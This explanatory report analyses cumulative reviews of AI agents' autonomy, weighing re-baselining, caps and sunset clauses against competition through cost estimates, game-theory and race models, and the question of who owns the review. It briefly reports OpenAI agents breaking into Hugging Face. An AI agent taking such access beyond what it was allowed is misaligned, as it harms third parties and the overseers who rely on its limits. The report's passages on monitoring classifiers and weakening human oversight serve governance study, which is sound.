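# Reviewing accumulated AI autonomy: one company alone or the whole industry

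## What a cumulative autonomy review is and why rivals matter to it

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running programs, editing files, sending messages or visiting websites. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to act without a user's involvement, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. With the same model, a developer can build an agent that asks before every step or one that never asks. Developers often increase autonomy gradually. One release lets the agent access more files, another lets it work longer, and somebody approves each change as it comes. An autonomy increment is one separately approved change that lets an AI system do more without a person's approval.

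A cumulative autonomy review examines all the autonomy a system has gained since a fixed reference point, not only the latest change. Depending on the result, the developer can set a new reference point, cap the total or let permissions expire. These reviews take time and sometimes mean giving up features, while competitors may hold none. It is an open question in AI governance whether one developer can keep holding them under that competition, and which parts need agreement between developers, outside standards or law.

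### How approved steps add up

In an invented example, a company sells a coding agent. In January the agent asks before it runs a test or edits a file, stops after thirty minutes and has no internet access. A person merges every change into the live software. Over the next twelve months the company approves five increases in the agent's autonomy.

| Month | Increment | Reason for approving it | What it adds to the earlier increments |
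|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runs tests without asking | Tests run in an isolated copy of the software | Nothing yet: a person still approves every edit |
| 4 | Edits files without asking | A person reads every change before the merge | The agent can write a test and then run it, so it can run any code it writes |
| 7 | Works for eight hours instead of thirty minutes | The kind of work stays the same | A person who used to look in sixteen times in eight hours now looks in once |
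| 9 | Reaches listed websites | The list holds only documentation and code libraries | Text by strangers reaches an agent that runs code for hours unwatched |
| 12 | Merges low-risk changes into live software | The changes are small and easy to undo | For these changes nobody reads the code before the merge any more |

The people who approved file edits in month 4 expected a person to check the agent's work. In month 12 the company removed that check for some changes, and nobody reopened the earlier decision. The people who approved website access were judging an agent that could not deploy anything. Everyone involved may have done their job, but nobody assessed an agent that takes in outside text, writes code for eight hours and deploys part of it by itself.

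The total risk can grow too large even when the increments do not interact. Suppose the company approves any increment that adds no more than t to the agent's risk. If R(k) is the risk after k increments, each approval checks that R(k) − R(k−1) ≤ t. After five increments, the total added risk, R(5) − R(0), can reach 5t even though every increment passed its check. A cumulative review compares that total with a separate limit. Nobody can measure a coding agent's risk this exactly, but the problem would remain even with exact measurements, because limiting the risk each increment adds does not limit the number of increments.

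Real products have moved in a similar direction. Anthropic's coding agent once required approval by default for every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode hands most of those approvals to a classifier, an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. It began as a research preview on one plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026, and an update dated 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps. The last step of the invented example is also realistic. Amplifying, which publishes figures on coding agents, found no human reviewer on record for 54.5% of 268 merged code changes by agents in July and August 2026. The sample is small, and some of those changes may have been reviewed without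 a record.

Some of the growth in autonomy needs no approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models alone do not explain it. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they still supervise it, but in a different way. A reviewer who worked only from the list of approved increments would miss these changes, so the review has to cover what people let the agent do as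 well as what the developer permits.

### Three mechanisms and what each takes from users

Re-baselining means assessing the current system against a fixed earlier version, and making the current system the new reference if it passes. For the invented agent, the company would keep the January version, give both versions the same tasks (including long unattended runs and misleading web pages) and compare the damage each causes. If the December version passes, it becomes the new reference, and users lose little, mostly the weeks they wait for a sixth increment. If it fails, the company withdraws increments until a version passes, and users lose something they already rely on, such as automatic merges.

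Medical devices offer a precedent. In older guidance, the US device regulator, the FDA, let manufacturers make a number of changes without a new submission, but each time they had to compare the changed device with the version the agency had most recently cleared, not with their own previous version. The agency's 2017 guidance kept that comparison and asked for multiple changes to be assessed "separately and in the aggregate", according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*. Manufacturers had complained about the burden while the guidance was in draft. Citeline's *Industry Urges FDA To Distinguish Between 510(k) Modification Factors* reported that they wanted the agency to drop wording that suggested they must repeatedly assess and document every incremental change for its cumulative effect.

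The result of a review depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic tested auto mode against an average user clicking through permission prompts. Users approve 97% of those prompts, and in a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode therefore looks like an improvement and may well be one, though Anthropic commissioned the study and the testers were not working on their own code. But the comparison covers only one increase in autonomy, measured against human supervision that had already weakened. It doesn't show how far the whole product has moved from a fixed earlier version.

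The same figures are also a reason to avoid crude rollbacks. If people catch fewer than one dangerous command in seven, returning the invented agent to its January settings would restore the prompts but add little safety. A reviewer therefore has to compare how well the safeguards work in each version, not just count the prompts.

Each re-baselining moves the reference point, so the drift that the review was meant to catch can resume from one review to the next.

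An autonomy cap closes that gap by setting an upper limit on what a system may do without approval, no matter how many increments led there. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* provides a possible scale, with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A company could require the user to remain at least an approver for anything that touches live software. The invented agent would never get its month-12 increment, however clean its record. This mechanism burdens users the most, because it denies them safe uses along with dangerous ones and does not loosen when the model improves.

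Caps are also hard to write. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review that sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of a person. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is right in the sense that the agent can reach no new files or networks. Auto-review would therefore change nothing under a cap that lists permissions, but it would be a large change under a cap on what happens without a *person's* approval. The second wording is closer to the purpose of a cumulative autonomy review, although users can undermine it through their own settings. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

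A sunset clause ends a permission or feature on a set date unless it is approved again. Suppose every permission of the invented agent lasts six months. The permission to run tests, granted in month 2, comes up for renewal in month 8, and whoever renews it has to look at an agent that by then edits files and works for eight hours. The clause makes people review old decisions in new circumstances, even if nobody has noticed a problem. It also makes the agent less predictable for users. A team that built its nightly work around the agent may find one morning that it stopped at the first prompt. Renewals can also become routine, just as permission prompts did. Staggered dates make this worse, because each renewal then concerns one permission and nobody is obliged to look at the total. A single expiry date for all permissions would fix that, but a late renewal would then cause more disruption.

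### Where rivals come in

All three mechanisms would be easier to keep if customers could not go elsewhere. But many companies sell coding agents, and competitors take similar steps within months. OpenAI wrote on 30 April 2026 that it had released Auto-review the week before. Anthropic made auto mode its default in August. Gomes and McPeak describe a comparable feature in the code editor Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. If a company's review had held back this increment of autonomy, its competitors would still have sold it. Anthropic reports about 25% more proposed code changes among business customers who adopted auto mode. This is the vendor's own figure, and customers who choose auto mode may differ from those who do not, but it gives an idea of what a rollback could take away.

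Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is about catastrophic risk and applies only partly to product autonomy. When a coding agent wrecks a database, much of the harm falls on the customer who bought it, and some customers will pay for a safer one. A developer gets no such reward for preventing harm to third parties. How much a careful developer loses on balance is an empirical question.

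There are four ways to bring cumulative autonomy reviews about:

1. Unilateral adoption, in which one developer binds itself whatever its rivals do. It can start tomorrow, and the same management can end it just as quickly.
2. Shared commitments, which several developers make together without legal force. They ease the fear of being the only one to slow down, as long as each company believes that the others are keeping their word.
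3. Standards checked by outsiders. An independent body defines what a proper review contains and an assessor verifies that it took place. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which could give such an assessor something definite to check.
4. Imposed review, which a law requires, or a body with power over all the developers concerned. Rivals cannot opt out, but the rule may come late and fit the products badly.

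In practice, companies combine unilateral and industry-wide approaches. Anthropic separates the plans it expects to carry out alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It thinks the best way to put those recommendations into effect is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers, and it sees a role for auditors and standards bodies in the meantime.

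Three mechanisms and four arrangements make twelve combinations, and the question is which mechanisms survive under which arrangements. A mechanism survives only if the company still holds the review on schedule, and still acts on a bad result, after a rival has shipped the feature that the review holds back.

### How direct the evidence is

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a formal cumulative review of a product's autonomy. Public documentation of agents is thin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. Only four had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's tests and risks) for the agent itself, not just the underlying model. The index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. It covers only public material up to 31 December 2025, so some companies may hold cumulative reviews privately.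 Anthropic's tests of auto mode are unusually detailed, but they assess a single increase in autonomy. Its figures on autonomy in use track a trend over several months but are not tied to any decision.

Evidence on whether reviews last under competition therefore has to come from similar practices. Anthropic's periodic risk reports are the closest, because they cover all its publicly deployed models together every three to six months, though they address catastrophic risk rather than what a coding agent may do without being asked. Training pauses and withheld releases offer some evidence on whether a company will accept delay while others continue. However, they usually follow a particular alarm, whereas a cumulative review has to take place even when nothing has gone wrong.

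On the customer's side, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that "agent roles accumulate permissions over time" and recommends scheduled reviews to remove the unused ones. Customers who follow this advice lose only access that nobody was using, which is a smaller sacrifice than a developer makes by withdrawing an increment of autonomy that sells.

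The most established similar reviews are outside AI. Nuclear plants undergo periodic safety reviews in addition to routine ones. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says in a 2025 draft guide that the periodic reviews cover "the cumulative effects of plant ageing and plant modifications". IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* recommends an interval of ten years, which would be far too long for an agent that gains five increments of autonomy in one year. These reviews and the FDA's rules for changed medical devices show that engineers can assess accumulated change as a whole. They are much weaker evidence about a company acting alone, because a device maker that adds up its changes knows that its competitors must do the same.

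## Estimating what the review costs against faster rivals

A developer can estimate the cost of a cumulative autonomy review by comparing two versions of the coming year, one in which it ships every autonomy increment as soon as somebody approves it and one in which it holds the review and acts on the result. The cost is the difference between the two, so it excludes security tests the company would run anyway and delays to features that would have flopped.

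### What to count

Staff time is the easiest cost to estimate. The company adds up the weeks employees spend restoring the reference version, writing the comparison tasks and judging the results, then multiplies the total by the weekly cost of an employee. It then adds the computing bill for the tests.

While a feature waits for review, the company loses the margin (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) that the feature would have earned. Developers acknowledge this cost more readily than they measure it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's newer requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These requirements include the safety case, a written argument with evidence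 that a system is safe enough. Both remarks concern whole models, so they are little help in estimating the cost of holding back a single product permission.

The best public cost figure is for monitoring. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" (inference compute is the processing power a model uses to produce its output). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) shortened this to "roughly 20% compute overhead" and called it a fifth of the machine, which overlooks that the 20% applies only to monitored compute. If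 OpenAI monitored 30% of its inference compute, the overhead would be 6% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose the share it monitors, and that a spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and will not be passed on to customers.

The 20% figure is an estimate, and OpenAI says the cost varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. The figure is also for close surveillance of risky research runs, whereas a review of a coding agent may need only a sample of sessions, enough to learn what people let the agent do. So 20% is a reasonable planning figure for the sessions the company monitors, but not for its whole computing bill.

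Lost business is the hardest cost to estimate. Some customers leave because the company caps or withdraws a feature, some never sign up, and others stay but use the agent less.

A review also brings the developer private gains to set against these costs. It may prevent incidents that the company would have to repair, refund and apologise for. It may reduce legal claims and insurance premiums, which the company should keep separate from incident costs so that it does not count the same lawsuit twice. And it may win buyers who will not sign without evidence of control. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same incentives for AI companies in general, but notes that buyers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Few buyers can inspect a complex AI system, so a review won't win contracts unless people outside the company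 know about it, though it may still prevent accidents.

### The break-even share of customers

Call the private gains G and the combined cost of staff, delay and monitoring F. The company has N customers who each bring in a yearly margin m, and a share x of them leaves because of the review. Unilateral adoption pays if

G ≥ F + xNm.

The company breaks even when the share who leave is x* = (G − F) / Nm.

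Suppose the company with the invented coding agent has 2,000 business customers, each worth $10,000 a year in margin. Losing 1% of them costs $200,000 a year. These figures and those in the table are invented. The table compares each mechanism with a company that ships all five increments and never reviews the total.

| Thousands of dollars a year | Re-baselining, agent passes | Re-baselining, agent fails | Autonomy cap | Sunset clause |
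|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and tests | 300 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Delay | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitoring | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Costs before anyone leaves (F)** | **600** | **600** | **200** | **400** |
| Fewer incidents | 200 | 700 | 700 | 400 |
| Lower liability | 50 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Buyers who demand assurance | 400 | 400 | 150 | 100 |
| **Private gains (G)** | **650** | **1,250** | **1,000** | **600** |
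| **Break-even share of customers (x\*)** | **0.25%** | **3.25%** | **4%** | **1%** |

Re-baselining takes five people ten weeks, at $5,000 per person per week, and the tests cost another $50,000. It also delays the sixth increment by four weeks, at a loss of $50,000 a week. If the agent fails, the company withdraws automatic merges for the year, which lowers the expected number of serious incidents from 0.5 to 0.15 a year. Each incident would cost the company $2 million. The cap also rules out automatic merges, but it needs less testing. The table lists no delay for the cap because the forbidden feature never launches, and it counts the lost sales under lost customers instead. The sunset clause puts all permissions up for renewal together, twice a year.

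The agent's inference costs $5 million a year. The company monitors a tenth of it at a 20% overhead, which comes to $100,000. Monitoring all of it would cost $1 million, and the review would then not break even in any of the four columns, even if the company kept every customer. How much the company monitors can therefore determine whether a review breaks even.

Suppose that 6% of customers leave when they cannot have automatic merges, at a cost of $1.2 million. The company then loses $400,000 a year under the cap, and $550,000 from a failed re-baselining. A passing result or a routine renewal drives away far fewer customers, because they keep what they have, but re-baselining with a pass leaves such a small margin that losing five customers would erase it.

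After a bad result, the company must separately decide whether to act on it. The $600,000 it has already spent no longer affects that choice. If it quietly ignores the failure, it keeps gains of about $650,000, because buyers who want assurance believe all is well. Acting on the failure adds $600,000 in gains, so it pays only if fewer than 3% of customers leave. If the buyers who want assurance could see that the company had ignored its own review, ignoring it would also lose their $400,000, and the threshold would rise to 5%. Outside checking can therefore make a company more likely to act on a result, even when the checker cannot punish it.

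### Harm that falls on outsiders

All these gains go to the company. But a bad automatic merge can also leak the personal data of people who have never bought anything from the developer. H is the expected harm to these outsiders that a review prevents. If G is less than the full private cost F + xNm, but G + H is greater, the company loses money on a review that is worth holding when everyone's losses are counted.

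Suppose H, the harm to outsiders that the cap prevents, is $900,000 a year. If 6% of customers leave, the cap costs $1.4 million and brings the company $1 million, so the company will drop it. But the total benefit, including H, is $1.9 million. Counting H raises the break-even share of lost customers from 4% to 8.5%, and between those figures a purely profit-minded company drops a cap it should keep. The social case for the cap is somewhat stronger than this, because the margin on customers who leave goes to a rival. However, the cap prevents less harm if those customers continue their risky activity elsewhere. If the departing 6% had made 40% of the automatic merges, and go on making them with a rival's agent, the cap prevents only $540,000 of harm to outsiders.

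Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In the formula, each of these moves part of H into G. Until that happens for coding agents, a developer that adopts a costly cap alone has to accept lower profits, and some will. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven only by profit in order to examine a worst case, and they say they don't find that assumption plausible.

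### Whether buyers punish restraint

Most of these estimates depend on the share x, and no developer appears to have published how many customers it lost by capping or withdrawing an agent feature. The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic reports about 25% more proposed code changes among adopters of auto mode, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Both figures suggest that buyers would miss such a feature. Amazon advises cloud customers to regularly audit what their agents are allowed to do, which suggests some demand for control. None of this evidence measures how many customers changed supplier.

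Theory gives a reason to expect some reward for restraint. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the model misbehaves. The provider and the firms can all pay for extra safety training. A firm that reduces its accident costs can produce more cheaply and take sales from its competitors, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The provider may invest too little, because its negotiated fees do not capture the full value of a safer model.

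A developer of coding agents is in roughly the same position as the provider in Tsoy's model. Its business customers want fewer wrecked databases and compete with one another, which creates demand for a safer agent, but the developer captures only part of the value they get from that safety. The comparison calls for caution because Tsoy covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, and because the main model has a single provider, so it doesn't cover customers moving to a less careful one.

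A company can measure some of this itself by withholding an increment of autonomy from a random group of customers for six months, then comparing their cancellations and spending with everyone else's. The result will probably understate x, because customers on annual contracts can't leave until renewal and a temporary gap annoys people less than a permanent cap. Even so, a rough measurement would be more useful to the company than a general belief that the market wants speed.

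### Two games

The share of customers who leave also depends on what the rival does. If every comparable agent has the same cap, customers can't avoid it by switching, so x is zero and the cap earns the company $800,000 a year instead of losing it $400,000.

Game theory can model this situation with two similar companies that each decide whether to hold reviews. If both do, each gets a payoff of 6, because fewer accidents frighten buyers away from coding agents in general. If neither does, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 2 and its rival gets T, for temptation.

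| | Rival reviews | Rival does not review |
|---|---|---|
| **Company reviews** | 6 each | Company 2, rival T |
| **Company does not review** | Company T, rival 2 | 3 each |

If T is 8, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When its rival reviews, a company gets 8 by skipping and 6 by reviewing. When its rival skips, the company gets 3 by skipping and 2 by reviewing. Skipping is better either way, so both skip and get 3, although both would get 6 if they both reviewed. Promising to review doesn't help by itself, because a company gains 2 by breaking the promise while its rival keeps it. A penalty of more than 2 for skipping would make reviewing the better choice whatever the rival does. If an inspector catches only half of the skipped reviews, the penalty has to exceed 4.

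Repeating the choice can partly replace the inspector. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and each stops reviewing for good once the other has skipped. A company that skips then gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later year, so reviewing is the better choice if the company values next year's payoff at 40% or more of this year's. Askell and colleagues also expect collective action problems to be easier to solve when companies interact repeatedly. But the threat to stop reviewing works only if each company can see whether the other skipped, and carrying it out means that nobody reviews anything.

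If T is 5, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If its rival reviews, a company does better by reviewing too, with a payoff of 6 against 5. If its rival skips, it does better by skipping, with 3 against 2. Both companies reviewing and both skipping are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. If a company believes that its rival will review with probability p, reviewing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) and skipping is worth 5p + 3(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/2, so credible, visible evidence that raises p above 1/2 for each company is enough to make both review without a penalty. If T is 8, such evidence would not be enough, because skipping has the higher payoff at every value of p.

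Askell and colleagues use a general version of this table to identify five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust between companies (a higher p), a larger shared gain from cooperating (the 6), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (so that the lone reviewer gets more than 2), a lower T, and a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 3). In the stag hunt, raising the lone reviewer's payoff from 2 to 2.5 lowers the confidence needed to cooperate from one half to one third. A company can do that without anyone's agreement, for example by finding a cheaper way to run its comparison tests.

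An autonomy cap most resembles the prisoner's dilemma, at least where customers want the feature it forbids. The cap is permanent and easy to spot in a product comparison, and the rival can sell what the company refuses to offer. In the worked example, 120 customers switch companies. A joint promise to keep the same cap would need enforcement.

Re-baselining is harder to classify because the type of game depends on the result. Passing delays a company by a few weeks, which many companies could accept alone or would accept if they knew that rivals were doing the same. A company that fails has to withdraw something that competitors still sell, and T rises sharply. Since nobody knows the result in advance, companies have a reason to agree on what a company must do if it fails before they run the tests.

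For sunset clauses, 5 seems closer as long as staff prepare each renewal early and few permissions lapse. But a company can renew everything without looking. A rival can check that a renewal took place, but it will struggle to tell whether anybody considered the agent as a whole. To reassure rivals, the company would have to show them some of its reasoning as well as a date and a signature.

The payoffs are open to dispute. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) concerns a far larger contest, the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). It sets out the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and then rejects it, arguing that racing raises the racer's own risks, brings less than people expect and provokes opponents to race as well. It also warns against giving weight to the specific numbers beyond their order, which applies here too. A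 manager who believes that T is 8 will skip the review even if the true figure is 5.

### What the formal race models add

The two games take their payoffs as given, whereas formal race models derive the pressure to cut safety from assumptions about speed, skill and rivalry. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race to build the first powerful AI, so precautions hold a team back. The winner's system works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad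 as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

s = μ / (en),

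or at full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity it is zero.

For reviews, μ is the most useful part of the result. When μ is high, skill decides the race and skipping precautions gains a company little. For example, if customers choose coding agents mainly on code quality, a rival benefits little from skipping a four-week review. The temptation to skip the review is much greater if the agents are nearly interchangeable and the first to offer a feature takes the market.

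Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows its own and 42% when everyone knows everything. A team that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions. This result concerns information about capability, not about safety work, so it does not clearly count against visible assurance. A published review could do harm if it mainly showed rivals how far ahead or behind they were, but proof that a review took place and that the company acted on it need not reveal that.

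The model differs greatly from the market for coding agents. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which a disaster ruins every team, whereas coding-agent companies share a market, release new versions every few weeks and can survive each other's accidents. The model's teams also choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. Askell and colleagues allow for a race without a finish line, but they assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever moves first, and they acknowledge that latecomers often do better. They present their work as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction. They also acknowledge simplifying by assuming that companies either cooperate or defect, always on purpose, and that each understands perfectly what the other is doing. Real reviews vary in thoroughness, and a rival may not be able to tell how thorough one is.

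Two recent models let companies respond to each other. In one, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If this hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm gains by leaving. At a middling hazard, both racing and pacing (waiting for safety research to catch up) are equilibria, and at a high hazard only pacing is. Pacing together pays the firms at least as well as racing together when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. This expression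 is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down.

This also suggests that product autonomy fits the game with a low shared hazard, because when a coding agent destroys one customer's data, the rival's profits survive and may even rise. A low shared hazard favours racing and supports the more pessimistic reading of autonomy caps. Both companies would share the hazard of an accident bad enough to turn buyers against every coding agent, which would make mutual restraint easier to sustain.

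Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder when firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which stopping is irreversible. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be self-sustaining. Faster detection usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can backfire at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. A company might likewise hold back its review until a competitor's is public, a temptation that simultaneous publication would remove.

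Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers pay a cost and also move more slowly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a similar race for money-like payoffs. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

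The researchers had predicted in advance that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and also when they were falling behind. These patterns need testing in a new study, and the participants were not running companies or putting outsiders at risk. If the patterns do hold for companies, one that learns of a rival's skipped review will be more inclined to skip its own, especially when it is already losing customers.

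## Choosing who owns the review and can enforce it

In the worked example, a company whose agent fails its review gains by acting on the failure only if fewer than 3% of its customers leave. If more would leave, whoever switches off automatic merges costs the company money and may miss a sales target. So before the tests begin, the company has to choose a review owner (the person or body responsible for holding the review and acting on its result) and make sure the owner can change the product.

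### Five jobs

A cumulative autonomy review involves five jobs: keeping a record of each increase in autonomy, assessing the total, deciding what to do, enforcing the decision in the product, and checking that the other four were done.

An assessor cannot count an increase in autonomy that nobody recorded. Developers could borrow the format of the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for security teams that use AI agents. It is a table with one row per workflow. Each row records how independently the agent may perform each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible, what would reopen the decision and when the permission expires. Without such a table, a team has to work out what its agent may do from settings, manuals and colleagues' memories.

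A developer should add another column for the safeguards each approval relied on. For the invented coding agent, the month 4 entry would state that a person reads every file edit before the merge. When somebody proposed automatic merges in month 12, the record would show that the change would remove the safeguard behind the earlier approval.

The people who assess the total autonomy need to understand both the model's behaviour and what customers do with the agent. They should not include anyone who built or approved the individual increases, since a bad result would reflect on that person's earlier judgement. Deciding how to respond is a separate task that requires weighing expected harm against lost sales, and whoever decides needs authority over both.

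A decision takes effect only when an engineer changes a setting, and sometimes no suitable setting exists. According to the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, few of the products that agents connect to can require approval for one kind of action while letting another run freely. If a company cannot enforce a permission as recorded, the framework recommends lowering it to a level that the company can enforce. It also recommends giving the agent a separate identity for each workflow, because an agent that uses one identity for every workflow has its broadest permissions in all of them. Before the review, the company with the coding agent would have to build a switch that controls automatic merges without affecting file edits.

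The checker compares the record with the live settings and confirms that the review took place. This job should go to someone who did none of the other jobs.

### Candidate owners

The ratings in this table are judgements about a typical company.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the agent | Independence from sales | Power to switch a feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product head | Knows every feature and its users | Low, since growth is the job | Immediate |
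| Security or risk function | Knows permissions and incidents, less about model behaviour | Moderate, depending on pay and reporting line | None unless the company grants it |
| Safety team | Knows model behaviour, less about customers | Moderate | Usually advice only |
| Chief executive | Relies on summaries | Low to moderate, since the job includes revenue | Complete |
| Board committee | Relies on occasional briefings | Fairly high, less so for directors with large shareholdings | Through orders to management |
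| Outside trustees | Rely on what the company tells them | High if they hold no shares | Indirect, mostly through board appointments |

Nobody in the table does well in all three columns. The product head could switch off automatic merges immediately but has the strongest reason not to. The trustees have no such reason, but they may not know the feature exists.

Power is the easiest of the three to change, because a company can simply grant it. It can't simply give trustees an engineer's knowledge or stop a product head from caring about growth. That favours an owner who already has reasonable knowledge and independence and lacks only power. In most companies, this is the head of the security or risk function. The safety team can then do the assessment, and the product team can keep the record, since it is the first to know when something changes.

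In one sample row of the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, by contrast, the network security lead both answers for an agent that cleans up old firewall rules and decides whether to renew its permissions. This is sensible for a security team, which itself suffers from the agent's mistakes. A developer's product head has different incentives, because they get credit for a feature's sales while customers and outsiders bear much of the damage.

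A start-up with thirty employees may have no head of risk. The chief executive then has to own the review, and a director with no part in daily management can do the checking.

### The three lines model and the EU Code

Companies in other industries have long divided risk work in a similar way. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Three Lines Model* (2020), operating managers run the business and manage its risks, while a risk function advises, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit examines the work of both and answers to the board, so that managers cannot easily suppress its findings.

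Jonas Schuett applied this division to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams are the operating managers, risk and compliance specialists oversee them, and internal auditors check both. Schuett expects this to help a company find risks that no team covers, improve its risk practices, and let its board supervise management more effectively, but warns against overstating these effects. Accumulated autonomy is a good example of a risk that no team covers.

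The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the "three lines of defence" model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. A coding-agent company could repeat that failure if it hired a head of risk and an auditor but still let the product head win every argument.

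Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code describes four roles for managing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Role in the Code | Who would normally hold it | Matching job in a review of the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Hearing appeals |
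| Ownership | Executives who run research or product, with their operating managers | Keeping the record, carrying out decisions |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product | Leading the review |
| Assurance | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate | Checking that the review took place |

Under the Code, the head of product owns the risk, which is reasonable because product decisions create it. Owning the review is a separate responsibility, and the Code's ban on combining monitoring with research or product work is a good argument for giving it to someone else. The Code covers systemic risk, so it doesn't require companies to assign these roles for ordinary coding accidents, but a company that has already filled them could use the same people.

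### How Anthropic assigns the decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out who decides on the company's periodic Risk Reports. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board normally learns of their decision only after they have made it, when they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, along with the report and the internal feedback.

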